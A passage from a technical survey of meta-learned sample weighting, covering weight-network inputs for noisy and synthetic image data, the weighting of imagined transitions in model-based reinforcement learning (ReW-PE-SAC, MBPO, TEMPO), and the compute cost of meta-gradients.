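If the loss is the weight network's only input, all samples with the same loss get the same weight. Suppose 100 samples have a loss of about 2. Sixty have wrong labels and an alignment of −1, and forty are correct but hard, with an alignment of +1. The alignments add up to −20, so the weight of all 100 falls, including the forty from which the learner had the most to learn. With the proportions reversed, all 100 would gain weight, including those with wrong labels. Training the weight network longer can't fix this, because the loss alone doesn't distinguish wrong labels from hard but correct samples.

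In one of Du and colleagues' benchmarks, a useful synthetic picture and a mislabelled one can both have a high loss. The task is to tell from a photograph whether a person is blonde. In the training photographs, all the blonde people are women and all the others are men, so Du and colleagues used an image generator to produce the missing combinations, such as blonde men. A learner that relies on sex as a shortcut will have a high loss on a good picture of a blonde man, even though training on that picture corrects the shortcut. It will also have a high loss on a picture of a woman labelled "not blonde" if the generator mistakenly made the hair blonde while turning a dark-haired man into a woman.

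What a given loss indicates about an example also changes during training. At the start, the learner has a high loss on nearly every example. Much later, a large network may have memorised the wrong labels, so that its loss on them is as low as on the right ones.

### Adding to the loss

One remedy, used by Holtz and colleagues, is to keep more of the classifier's output by replacing the loss with a list of margins, one for each class. To get the margin for a class, they subtract the probability the classifier gives that class from the probability it gives the correct class. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.92 however the remaining 0.6 is distributed. If all of it goes to one wrong class, the classifier is wrong and the margin for that class is −0.2. If nine other classes share it equally, the classifier is right and each of their margins is 0.33. A network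 that takes in the margins can treat the two cases differently. It can also identify the class the label names, because the margin for that class is always zero.

A second model's loss can also help the weight network. Nguyen and colleagues give their weight network two losses for each image, one from the small network and one from the large network. A high loss for the small network alone suggests a hard image that is still learnable, while a high loss for both is more suspicious. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest, their method reached 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 77.3 for a fixed balance between the two kinds of label and 81.7 for a method that corrects the balance class by class. The large network had trained on the same unbalanced data, so its loss was hardly an independent check.

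Wang and colleagues describe each token to the weight network with 74 numbers. These include the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the token, how spread out their predictions are, the token's position in the answer, and each model's 32 highest probabilities. To find out which inputs mattered, they retrained the 1.7-billion-parameter student with one kind of input at a time. Equal weights scored 25.1 percent and the full method scored 27.3. Position alone scored 25.2, the gap between the two models' log-probabilities 25.4, the lists of highest probabilities 25.7, and the spread of the teacher's predictions 26.8. The teacher's spread alone thus gave about three quarters of the full method's gain over equal weights. An existing method that uses a fixed rule based on the spread of predictions scored 25.8, a point less than the learned rule that used only the teacher's spread.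 Learning the rule may account for that point, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

The form of the data also affects the design. Imagined transitions come in sequences, so Huang and colleagues weight them with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Calian and colleagues use a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and give it the text itself instead of hand-made features.

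### A test of inputs on synthetic images

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test of the weight network's inputs, using synthetic data. The learner was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs. The researchers chose four benchmarks in which the test images differ from the training images in a known way, and drew the held-out set from the same distribution as the test images.

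One of the four benchmarks is CelebA, the hair-colour task. In Waterbirds, the training photographs show land birds only in forests and waterbirds only on water, while the test set mixes birds and backgrounds evenly. In Texture, the learner trains on ordinary photographs and then has to recognise objects whose surface texture doesn't match their shape. PACS contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and the learner trains on one style and is tested on another, in all 12 pairings. Du and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to edit real training images for three of the benchmarks, and took a published set of generated images for Waterbirds. This gave them about as many synthetic images as original ones.

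Their weight network has three layers and divides its sigmoid outputs by their sum over the batch. It takes in 26 numbers for each image. Twelve are the image's similarities to its three nearest images in each of four sets: the current training batch, the current held-out batch, the whole training set and the whole held-out set. An image with very close neighbours in the training set may be redundant, and one that is far from everything may be an outlier. Another input is the share of the image's three nearest training images that have the same label as it does. This could separate the sixty wrong labels from the forty hard samples in the example above, if the hard samples have the same labels as their neighbours and the wrongly labelled images don't.

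Five more numbers describe the image's position relative to the centre of its class in the training set and in the held-out set, and to the centre of the current held-out batch. Three come from a separate classifier that Du and colleagues train beforehand without sample weights: how often its prediction for the image changed from right to wrong, the length of the image's gradient and the size of the error. The last five are learned codes for the class and for whether the image is real or synthetic.

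The table gives the average accuracy in percent. In the last four rows only the inputs to the weight network differ.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 67.35 |
| All images, equal weights | 68.26 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 68.84 |
| Best heuristic | 70.86 |
| Du and colleagues' network, raw image as input | 68.20 |
| The same, training loss as input | 69.85 |
| The same, ResNet features as input | 71.77 |
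| The same, all 26 numbers as input | 73.75 |

The full method beat equal weights by 5.5 points and the best heuristic by 2.9. The gains were very uneven, at more than 11 points on Waterbirds and on PACS when the training style was photographs, but only 0.3 points on PACS when it was art.

Du and colleagues' version of Meta-Weight-Net differs from their own method in more than its input. It uses batches of 64 images instead of 1,024, and it doesn't divide the weights by their sum, although Shu and colleagues' code does. The row with the training loss as input is therefore the better comparison, and relative to that row the richer inputs add 3.9 points. On CelebA, where a high loss can mean two opposite things, the loss gave 78.3 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for equal weights and 85.0 percent for the full set of inputs.

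Raw images did worst, partly because the weight network is small, according to Du and colleagues. Three layers are too few to learn good features from pixels, and a much larger network would make the meta-gradient take more computation. The "ResNet features" are the learner's own internal description of the image, so they supply good features with little extra computation. The two-point gap between them and the full set is harder to interpret, because nine of the full set's 26 numbers measure how an image relates to the held-out set, and the ResNet features include no such comparison. The gap may therefore come from additional information about the target distribution rather than from a better description of each image. The ablation also replaces all the inputs at once, so it can't show whether a particular input, such as the real-or-synthetic label, helps.

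The best heuristic also uses target data. It trains a separate classifier on the held-out images, then discards the 5 percent of training images whose labels that classifier finds least likely. When the classifier was trained on the original training images instead, the same rule gave 62.9 percent, 8 points less. Access to the target distribution therefore matters a great deal, whatever the method, but it isn't sufficient. Importance weighting did worse than equal weights even though it also uses the held-out images. It trains a classifier to tell them from the training images and gives more weight to training images that resemble them.

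The comparison with the heuristic is fair in this respect because both methods learn from the same target images, but the comparison with equal weights is less fair. Waterbirds has 1,439 held-out images and only 1,139 original training images, so a developer could train the learner on the held-out images instead. The comparison doesn't include a learner trained that way, or one trained on the original images alone. It shows that weighting improved the use of a mixed dataset, but not that the synthetic images were worth adding or that weighting was the best use of the target data.

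Du and colleagues also repeated part of the test with a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, on Waterbirds, CelebA and Texture. The average was 66.3 percent with equal weights, 65.8 with Meta-Weight-Net, 70.0 with the heuristic and 71.6 with the full method. On CelebA the heuristic did better, by 86.4 to 85.2.

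## Weighting imagined transitions in reinforcement learning

Du and colleagues had all their synthetic images before training began. Imagined transitions instead come from a model that is still learning, and one transition often starts where another ended. Huang and colleagues designed ReW-PE-SAC for this situation.

### Policies, critics and replayed experience

At each step a program observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. Its policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps until the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1.

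The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The critic is a network that estimates it. An action's value should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the Bellman error measures how far the critic is from satisfying this on one transition:

$$Q(s,a)-\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is an action that the policy picks in $s'$. The critic trains by reducing the square of this error. A slowly changing copy of the critic usually supplies the value inside the brackets, which training treats as a constant.

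Most of the methods below build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns without a model of the environment. SAC trains the policy to choose actions with a high $Q$ while staying somewhat random to keep exploring. A parameter called the temperature sets the weight given to randomness. SAC stores real transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so it uses each transition in many updates.

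A model-based method also uses the buffer to train a dynamics model, a network that predicts $s'$ from $s$ and $a$, and often the reward too. Feeding each predicted state back into the model gives a chain of imagined transitions, called a rollout. If the model predicts $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ where the environment would have produced $r$ and $s'$, the critic's target is off by roughly

$$(\hat r-r)+\gamma\,\big[Q(\hat s',a')-Q(s',a')\big].$$

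A wrongly predicted next state does little harm to the critic if its value is about the same as the correct state's, but even a small error can do a lot of harm if it changes whether a robot falls over.

### How errors build up over a rollout

Suppose a quantity grows by 5 percent per step and the model predicts 8 percent. The prediction is 2.9 percent too high after one step and 53 percent too high after 15, because the same small error compounds. With a real network, the error at each step also tends to get larger, because the rollout drifts into states outside the buffer, on which the model was never trained. The policy can make this worse, since training pushes it toward high predicted returns, including those that exist only because the model is wrong.

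Rollouts can also spread out too much. Many methods train an ensemble of networks and pick one at random for each step. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the differences between the networks then add noise to the environment's own randomness. The noise accumulates, and after some steps the imagined data can be too distorted to learn from.

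### Short rollouts

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), the remedy that most later work builds on. Earlier methods often started rollouts at the beginning of the task, so they needed long rollouts to reach its later parts. MBPO draws a state from the replay buffer, follows the current policy for only $k$ imagined steps, and stores the result. Many of these short rollouts together cover the whole task without a long chain of predictions. They also supply enough data for 20 to 40 policy updates per real step.

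Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how much worse the policy's real return can be than its return in these branched rollouts. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error under the current policy, $\epsilon_\pi$ the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. After collecting terms, the gap is at most

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

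Longer rollouts shrink the first term, because less of the data reflects the old policy, but they increase the second. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the sum only if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_m$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi=0.10$ and $\epsilon_m=0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\epsilon_m$ is above 0.10, the best length is zero, so the program should not use the model at all. A more pessimistic version of the bound, which assumes the model gets worse as fast as the policy changes, always gives zero. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring its error under new policies. The error grew more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

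The MBPO experiments also favored short rollouts. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but using single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that SAC reached after 3 million. Short rollouts from replayed states are still a common choice, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

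### Limits based on uncertainty

A fixed rollout length treats all states alike, though the model may be accurate for 50 steps from one state and wrong immediately from another. Several methods therefore use disagreement within an ensemble of networks as a sign of error. M2AC keeps the transitions on which the networks disagree least and lowers their predicted rewards in proportion to the remaining disagreement. MACURA, from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds a threshold that it adjusts during training. Infoprop, by Frauenknecht and colleagues, tries to remove the noise that comes from the ensemble and adds up the remaining uncertainty along the rollout. It stops the rollout if a single step or the whole path becomes too uncertain.

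Disagreement between networks reveals errors that differ from one network to another, which are common where data is scarce, but not errors that all the networks share. Infoprop's derivation explicitly assumes that model bias is negligible. To test what happens when the model itself is faulty, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran M2AC and MACURA on humanoid-stand, the task in which MBPO's model predicted rewards close to zero. Neither method did better than a random policy.

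The two methods recovered once Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the dynamics model by rescaling its targets and having it predict the next state instead of the difference from the current one. With both changes, MBPO itself beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed, while either change alone left returns low. They used one-step rollouts and didn't tune the two filters exhaustively, so longer rollouts or better settings might have changed the result. But it makes sense that choosing among a model's predictions helps little if nearly all of them have the same fault.

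### ReW-PE-SAC

Huang and colleagues object to fixed limits because such limits can discard accurate transitions, and because a transition's error doesn't determine its value to the learner. Their method is called Reweighted Probabilistic-Ensemble Soft-Actor-Critic.

The generator is an ensemble of $B$ networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample of the replay buffer, drawn with replacement and of the same size as the buffer. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states. For a given state and action, the program draws $M$ next states from each network's distribution and computes their rewards with the task's true reward function, which it is given. It then picks one of the $M\times B$ predicted states at random as the starting point of the next step.

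All the predictions for one step share a single weight, because one prediction alone does not indicate its accuracy. The weight network takes in the state, the action, and the standard deviations of the predicted rewards and of each dimension of the predicted next states. The standard deviations measure uncertainty. The state and action can help the network recognise regions where the model is unreliable even if the ensemble's predictions agree, and Huang and colleagues found that including these two inputs improved the weights.

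A step that looks safe may still start from a state that an earlier mistake has made unrealistic. The weight network therefore uses a gated recurrent unit to keep a running summary of the earlier steps in the rollout. A sigmoid turns the network's output into a weight between 0 and 1. The last layer's bias starts at 3, so the initial weights are about 0.95 and nearly all imagined transitions count almost fully at first.

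To train the weight network, the program draws real states from the buffer together with the sequences of actions that followed them, and imagines the outcomes of those actions. It then takes one trial update of the critic and one of the policy on the weighted transitions, with step size $\eta$. Let $J_Q$ be the critic's loss (half the squared Bellman error) and $J_\pi$ the policy's loss, and let a trial update turn $\theta_Q$ and $\theta_\pi$ into $\theta_Q'$ and $\theta_\pi'$. The post-update loss is $J_Q^{\text{real}}(\theta_Q')+J_\pi^{\text{real}}(\theta_\pi')$ on a batch of real transitions from the buffer. By the chain rule used for any weight network, its derivative is

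$$-\eta\sum_{i,h}\Big[\nabla J_Q^{(i,h)}(\theta_Q)\cdot\nabla J_Q^{\text{real}}(\theta_Q')+\nabla J_\pi^{(i,h)}(\theta_\pi)\cdot\nabla J_\pi^{\text{real}}(\theta_\pi')\Big]\frac{dw_\phi(x_{i,h})}{d\phi},$$

where $i$ numbers the rollouts and $h$ the steps within each.

The bracket adds two gradient alignments, one for the critic and one for the policy. If a transition helps one and harms the other, the weight follows the larger product, and which product is larger depends partly on the scale of the two losses. The critic's loss uses the predicted reward and next state, but the policy's loss uses only the state in which the transition starts. A badly predicted next state therefore affects the policy's alignment only at the following step, when it becomes the starting state.

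After updating the weight network, the program generates new rollouts to train the critic and policy. It multiplies the policy's temperature by 10 to make the actions more varied, then trains on both the weighted imagined transitions and real transitions. The real transitions keep the critic from drifting too far and allow learning to continue if the weights of the imagined transitions fall close to zero.

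### The 2021 tests

Huang and colleagues trained simulated robots on six tasks for 200,000 real steps, with eight random seeds per task. The table gives the average final return. The unweighted version is the same algorithm without the weight network. Huang and colleagues took the MBPO results for four tasks from earlier publications and ran MBPO themselves on SlimHumanoid and Swimmer.

| Task | Weighted | Unweighted | MBPO | SAC, 200,000 steps | SAC, 1 million steps |
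|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,614 | 4,034 | 4,333 | 922 | 4,995 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,780 | 11,854 | 10,759 | 6,129 | 10,284 |
| Hopper | 2,824 | 2,203 | 3,280 | 2,365 | 2,990 |
| SlimHumanoid | 11,756 | 1,437 | 2,950 | 1,892 | 29,123 |
| Swimmer | 82 | 27 | 26 | 50 | 87 |
| Walker2d | 4,962 | 2,674 | 4,155 | 1,643 | 5,094 |

Weighting raised the average on five of the six tasks. On Hopper, SlimHumanoid and Swimmer, the unweighted version did worse than SAC with the same number of real steps, so the imagined transitions may have done more harm than good there. The weighted version beat SAC on all six tasks. These results are consistent with the weights suppressing harmful transitions and keeping useful ones.

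The size of the benefit is much less certain. On SlimHumanoid the average with weighting was 11,756 and the standard deviation was 11,152, so a typical run may have been far from the average. If the reported standard deviations describe the spread over the eight runs, the gain of 580 on Ant is smaller than its standard error, while the gain on Hopper is more than four standard errors. The loss on HalfCheetah, the one case in which weighting did harm, is about ten standard errors, making it the clearest difference between the two versions.

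MBPO outperformed the weighted method on HalfCheetah and Hopper but did worse on the other four tasks. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of weighting because the algorithms differ in other ways. For example, MBPO has to learn the reward function, while Huang and colleagues' method is given the true one. On HalfCheetah, the unweighted version of their method beat MBPO, so the weights caused the method to fall behind there.

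In a separate test on Ant, Huang and colleagues weakened the dynamics model by cutting its hidden layers from four to two. Performance dropped sharply without weights but stayed about the same with them. This is more direct evidence that the weights protect the learner from model error, since only the model changed. But the test covers only one task and one way of weakening the model. A smaller network will often make errors where the predictions of the ensemble's members differ, and the weight network receives that difference as an input.

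### How the weights changed

Huang and colleagues also recorded the weights during one training run on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. The weights started near 0.95, fell early in training, rose in the middle and fell again toward the end. They attribute the early fall to an inaccurate dynamics model and the rise to its improvement. Later the model stopped improving while the critic continued to, so transitions that had once helped the critic were no longer accurate enough. This late fall suggests that the weights reflect the critic's progress as well as the model's accuracy.

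The weights also fell with depth, so later steps in a rollout counted for less. MBPO limits the influence of later steps by cutting every rollout at the same length, but a learned weight can reduce it gradually and by different amounts in different states. Huang and colleagues suggest that the weights could eventually be used to set the rollout length.

More random actions also led to lower weights, which is reasonable because the dynamics model was trained on fewer such actions. All these trends come from a single seed, and they show only that the weights moved in plausible directions. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the weights adapt usefully, which would require comparing them with a simple schedule that lowers the weight with depth and changes it over training.

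### Lower critic loss without a higher return

The weights are learned by minimising a loss on real transitions, but the aim of reinforcement learning is a high return. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on four tasks, weighting kept the critic's loss lower. This seems to have helped the return on Swimmer, where the unweighted critic's loss rose sharply after about 70,000 steps and the return began to fall at around the same time. On HalfCheetah, however, the weighted version had a lower critic loss but also a lower return.

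A low Bellman error guarantees neither accurate values nor a good policy. Suppose a critic overestimates the value of every action in every state by 10, in a task that never ends. With $\gamma=0.99$, the overestimate adds only $10-0.99\times10=0.1$ to the Bellman error. This doesn't affect the policy, because the order of the actions stays the same. But if two actions have nearly equal estimated values, an error of 0.1 in one of them can reverse their order and make the policy choose the worse action every time. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a rather imprecise critic is good enough for HalfCheetah.

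Another likely reason they give for the poor result on that task is that the weight network set the weights too low. The unweighted return of 11,854 suggests that most imagined transitions there were useful, in which case reducing their influence gives up some of the benefit of having a model. A sigmoid can't make up for this by giving the best transitions weights above 1.

### One replay buffer with several uses

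ReW-PE-SAC draws the real transitions that determine the weights from the same buffer it uses to train the learner, train the dynamics model and supply starting states for rollouts.

This reuse can make the weights too high. A dynamics model is usually most accurate on the transitions it was trained on, and the weight network trains on rollouts that start from those same states and repeat the recorded actions. The learner then trains on rollouts with more random actions, where the dynamics model is likely to be less accurate. The weight network receives these actions as inputs, but its training rollouts contain few examples of the harm they cause.

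The weights can also be too low for accurate imagined transitions that lead to new states, since the buffer contains few similar states. Huang and colleagues suspect that this explains the large variation between runs on Ant and SlimHumanoid, where the policy may have learned little from valid imagined transitions because there were too few real ones to show their value.

Old data in the replay buffer adds to the problem. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* lists as an advantage of imagined rollouts that they follow the current policy, while the buffer also contains transitions from older policies. A loss on replayed transitions therefore tests the learner partly on situations that the current policy no longer encounters, and may undervalue imagined data in the very situations where it adds something.

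One could keep some real transitions, preferably recent ones, out of the model's training data and use them to judge the weights. This would reduce the bias toward the model's training data, but it would leave less data for training the model when real data is already assumed to be scarce. Huang and colleagues leave building a better validation set to future work.

### Weighting the model's training data

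Another approach is to improve the generator. *Task-aware world model learning with meta weighting via bi-level optimization* (Yuan, Dou et al., 2023) applies the learned weights to the real samples that train the dynamics model. Its method, TEMPO, extends DreamerV2, which compresses images into internal states and trains its policy on rollouts of these states.

DreamerV2 trains its model to reproduce everything in the image equally well, whether or not it matters for the task. In a game of Pong, a model could get most of the picture right and still misplace the ball. TEMPO's weight network decides how much each recorded time step counts in the model's training, and it learns from a loss that measures only errors that affect the critic's estimates:

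$$\sum_t\Big(V(s_t^{\text{post}})-V(s_t^{\text{prior}})\Big)^2.$$

Here $s_t^{\text{prior}}$ is the state the model predicts before it receives the image at time $t$, $s_t^{\text{post}}$ is the state it infers afterwards, and $V$ is the critic's estimate of a state's value. A prediction error that doesn't change the value incurs no penalty.

As the policy improves, values rise and the gaps between them tend to grow, so the weight network might reduce the loss by lowering every weight, which would slow the model's training. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues normalise the values before computing the loss and restrict the weights to between 0.75 and 1.25. This range means TEMPO can't discard a sample, but it also keeps TEMPO close to DreamerV2 if the weights turn out to be poor, which is safer than letting weights fall to zero.

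On nine robot-control tasks and six Atari games, with three seeds each, TEMPO reportedly achieved higher final returns, learned faster and trained more stably than DreamerV2. Its advantage was large on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger, but the two methods were about equal at making a simulated figure walk. Giving more weight to samples with a larger value error made training unstable and did worse than TEMPO. This supports learning the weights, since the model can't necessarily learn from a sample with a large error. TEMPO was about 40 percent slower than DreamerV2 and used 80 percent more memory, even though it avoids a second pass through the model by treating the parameters before and after the trial update as equal.

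TEMPO and ReW-PE-SAC address different problems. If the model has too little capacity to predict everything, TEMPO can direct that capacity toward what matters for the task. It doesn't check the imagined transitions the model generates, so a bad one still counts at full weight in training the policy.

### Learning which states to query

A program can also avoid bad transitions by not generating them. In *Meta-Gradient Search Control*, Burega, Martin and colleagues (2024) learn a probability $d(\tilde s;\eta)$ for each state $\tilde s$ from which the program might start a model prediction. Here $\eta$ is a set of scores, one per state, that a softmax turns into probabilities, not a step size.

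Let $\bar\theta(\eta)$ be the critic's parameters after an average update on imagined transitions. The program then takes one more update on a real transition, which gives $\hat\theta$, and adjusts $\eta$ to minimise

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\bar\theta(\eta)\rVert^2,$$

treating $\hat\theta$ as a constant. The loss is small if the imagined updates have already brought the critic to where the real one would take it. Differentiating leads back to gradient alignment. The difference $\hat\theta-\bar\theta$ is the real update, so a state gains probability if the imagined update from it points in the same direction as the real one, by more than the average over states. Burega and colleagues' pseudocode computes $\hat\theta$ without the imagined update, which adds a term that discourages large imagined updates.

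One test of the method used a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end of the crossbar. Every 600 episodes the reward moved to the other end. The model didn't track the reward's location and predicted a reward of 0 or 1 at either end with equal probability, so its predictions there were often wrong. The learned probabilities were low at the ends. They were also low in the long corridor leading to the crossbar, where the correct values never change and further imagined updates are redundant. They were higher on the crossbar, where the values have to change each time the reward moves.

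Over 30 seeds, the method earned more reward than one that queried all states equally. It performed nearly as well as a hand-designed rule that used knowledge of the maze when the model was fixed, and better than that rule when the model had to be learned. Querying all states equally did worse as the number of imagined updates per real step grew, but the learned probabilities remained effective.

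This is a small experiment, but it tests a kind of error that uncertainty limits can miss. The models in an ensemble trained on the maze's long-run reward counts would all predict a reward at each end half the time, so their disagreement would be low exactly where the predictions are misleading. The meta-gradient detects the problem because updates from real transitions conflict with those from imagined ones. The method does not yet extend to large problems, since the loss requires a sum over every state and action. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the method would need another way to compute the loss.

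### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for imagined or diffusion-generated experience mostly use fixed rules to choose or weight it. *SD2AIL* (2025) generates extra expert demonstrations with a diffusion model, the kind of model many image generators use. It also trains a discriminator, a network that learns to recognise expert behavior, and more often samples the demonstrations with the largest discriminator error. Like a high training loss, a large discriminator error could come from a demonstration that is unusual but valuable, or from a bad one.

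*PrivORL* (2025) uses diffusion to create private versions of reinforcement-learning datasets, and applies its weights while training the generator. Its formula multiplies a generated sample's probability by $e^{\beta c}$, where $c$ measures the sample's novelty and $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts. In practice, it keeps the most novel samples in each batch. This may make the data more varied, but the rule does not measure whether a sample helps a learner.

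*Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a critic to choose each action before the model simulates it. Each stored transition is a one-step prediction, but the next one starts from the predicted state, so errors can still accumulate. A control version avoids this by starting every transition from a recorded state. Choosing actions by their estimated value is also risky, because if the critic overestimates an action, the method will generate more data about it. Meta-gradient weights could in principle correct this, because they are learned by comparing the result with real transitions.

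Some systems do all their reinforcement learning on imagined experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the policy first learns to imitate recorded behavior, then improves through reinforcement learning on rollouts from a learned model. The update rule uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. A large overestimate of one reward therefore can't dominate an update, although it can still make a bad action look good.

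The recent method most similar to ReW-PE-SAC may be Verma and colleagues' dialogue weighting. As future work, they suggest weighting each step separately so that the learner can use the good parts of a flawed dialogue. Huang and colleagues' recurrent weight network already weighted individual steps for simulated robots.

Other work focuses on improving the simulator. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which new real experience keeps improving the model while the policy trains inside it, because the quality of imagined training depends on the simulator's reliability. The repair by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil supports this priority. On humanoid-stand, learned weights would probably have fallen, since transitions with near-zero rewards push the critic away from the real ones. Lower weights might have restored performance to SAC's level, but they couldn't have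 made the bad predictions useful, as the repair did. Huang and colleagues' experiments don't test this case, because their method had the true reward function and so could not mispredict rewards.

The choice of tasks also limits what the 2021 results can show, because all six derive from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found that MBPO did well on six Gym tasks but failed to improve on a random policy in six of fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection that uses the same physics engine. Giving MBPO a perfect model helped, but in four of the six tasks where they tried this, it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Accurate imagined transitions therefore don't guarantee faster learning, and a weighting method that only removed errors would not have solved the problem.

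*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum, 2026) proves for a basic policy-learning algorithm that random reward errors with an average of zero add noise to the policy's gradient but don't bias it. The noise shrinks as the number of rollouts grows, so if imagined rollouts take little compute, generating more of them may deal with such errors better than weighting does. Learned weights are more useful when errors are systematic but confined to some states, as at the ends of the maze. The obvious next test is to add learned weights to a repaired dynamics model on the DeepMind tasks and compare the result with SAC and with the same model without weights.

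## Differentiating through more of training: horizon and cost

Most of the methods described so far evaluate a sample's weight by the loss on real data after a single learner update. This already makes training several times slower, and it can favor the wrong samples because some of a sample's benefit or harm appears only later. A longer horizon can correct this, but it takes more computation and much more memory.

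### The cost of looking one step ahead

An ordinary update takes one forward pass, which computes the losses, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The one-step loop takes three of each, for the trial update, the real loss and the actual update. The backward pass for the real loss takes the most compute, because it continues back through the trial update to the sample weights. This requires differentiating a gradient, so the program has to keep the trial update's intermediate results in memory until that pass finishes.

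Xu and colleagues report that training with meta-gradients takes three to seven times as long as ordinary training. Meta-Weight-Net could take four days on four V100 GPUs to train on only about 50,000 web images. To reduce this time, they use the fact that the alignment is a sum over the learner's layers. A small extra network picks a few layers to include, and the program skips the meta-gradient for the rest. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this cut an iteration of Meta-Weight-Net from 933 to 284 milliseconds. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent wrong labels rose from 89.6 to 90.5 percent. Xu and colleagues suspect that the skipped layers contributed mostly noise, but they also added a loss term that pulls the average training and real gradients together at the last layer, which may explain part of the gain.

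Memory use also grows with batch size. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a batch of 256 images fit on one RTX A6000 GPU, but their preferred batch size of 1,024 needed more memory. A larger weight network also needs more memory, to hold two gradient vectors of the same size as $\phi$.

Updating the data weights less often also saves compute. *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024) weights whole sources of data and recomputes their alignments only once every several learner updates. This works as long as the usefulness of a source changes slowly.

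### Estimating alignment from two losses

A program can also avoid the expensive backward pass. Moving the learner a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $-\gamma$, the direction that lowers the real loss, changes the loss on sample $i$ by about $-\varepsilon\,\gamma\cdot g_i$. Therefore

$$\gamma\cdot g_i\approx\frac{\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta-\varepsilon\gamma)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The program takes one small gradient step on the real data and measures the loss on every training sample before and after it. For small steps, if this lowers a sample's loss, training on that sample would also lower the loss on the real data. Two forward passes over the training samples are therefore enough to estimate how well each sample's gradient aligns with the real-data gradient, without computing a separate gradient for each one.

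In the earlier two-sample example, the learner is at $\theta=0$ and the real gradient is $-1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the step moves it to $\theta=0.1$. The loss on the sample at 1.2 falls from 0.72 to 0.605, which gives an estimated alignment of 1.15. The loss on the sample at $-1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.605, which gives $-1.05$. The exact values are 1.2 and $-1$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the estimates closer to these values, until rounding errors become large relative to the change in loss.

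*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) used this symmetry to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3-8B. It trained the model for a full pass over 1,024 examples of the target task instead of a single step, and averaged the change in each candidate's loss over four points in training. In most tests, the chosen data led to a lower test loss than data chosen by existing methods. ToV chose the data only once, so the selection couldn't adapt as the final model learned.

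Even with the shortcut, a loop that keeps the trial update needs three backward passes through the learner for each update of the weights, according to the later paper by Du and colleagues. Penalty methods, which don't differentiate through an update, need one or two.

### What one step misses

Later updates can undo a sample's immediate effect or build on it. To include them, suppose the weights stay fixed while the learner takes $k$ updates from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_k$. Let $H_t$ be the Hessian of the weighted training loss at $\theta_t$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the training gradient changes when the parameters move. A small change in $\theta_t$ changes $\theta_{t+1}$ by the same amount multiplied by $I-\eta H_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding up the effects of sample $i$ at every update gives

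$$\frac{dL_{\text{real}}(\theta_k)}{dw_i}=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma(\theta_k)^{\top}\,(I-\eta H_{k-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\,g_i(\theta_t).$$

For $k=1$, there are no factors between $\gamma$ and $g_i$, and the formula reduces to gradient alignment. Each further update adds one term to the sum and one factor to every earlier term.

These factors can reverse the sign of a sample's influence. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the step size is 0.1. Each later update multiplies a change in the steep direction by 0.9 and one in the gentle direction by 0.999. After 50 updates, about 0.5 percent of the steep change and 95 percent of the gentle change remain. Now take a sample whose alignment is $-0.5$ in the steep direction and $+0.1$ in the gentle one. The one-step formula adds these to get $-0.4$ and lowers the sample's weight. If the real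 gradient is the same 50 updates later, the two parts are about $-0.003$ and $+0.095$, so the sample was worth learning from. A machine-written text with sound content in an odd format might behave like this, if other data soon corrects the format while the content stays learned. The opposite can happen when a sample brings a quick gain that fades and a small harm that lasts.

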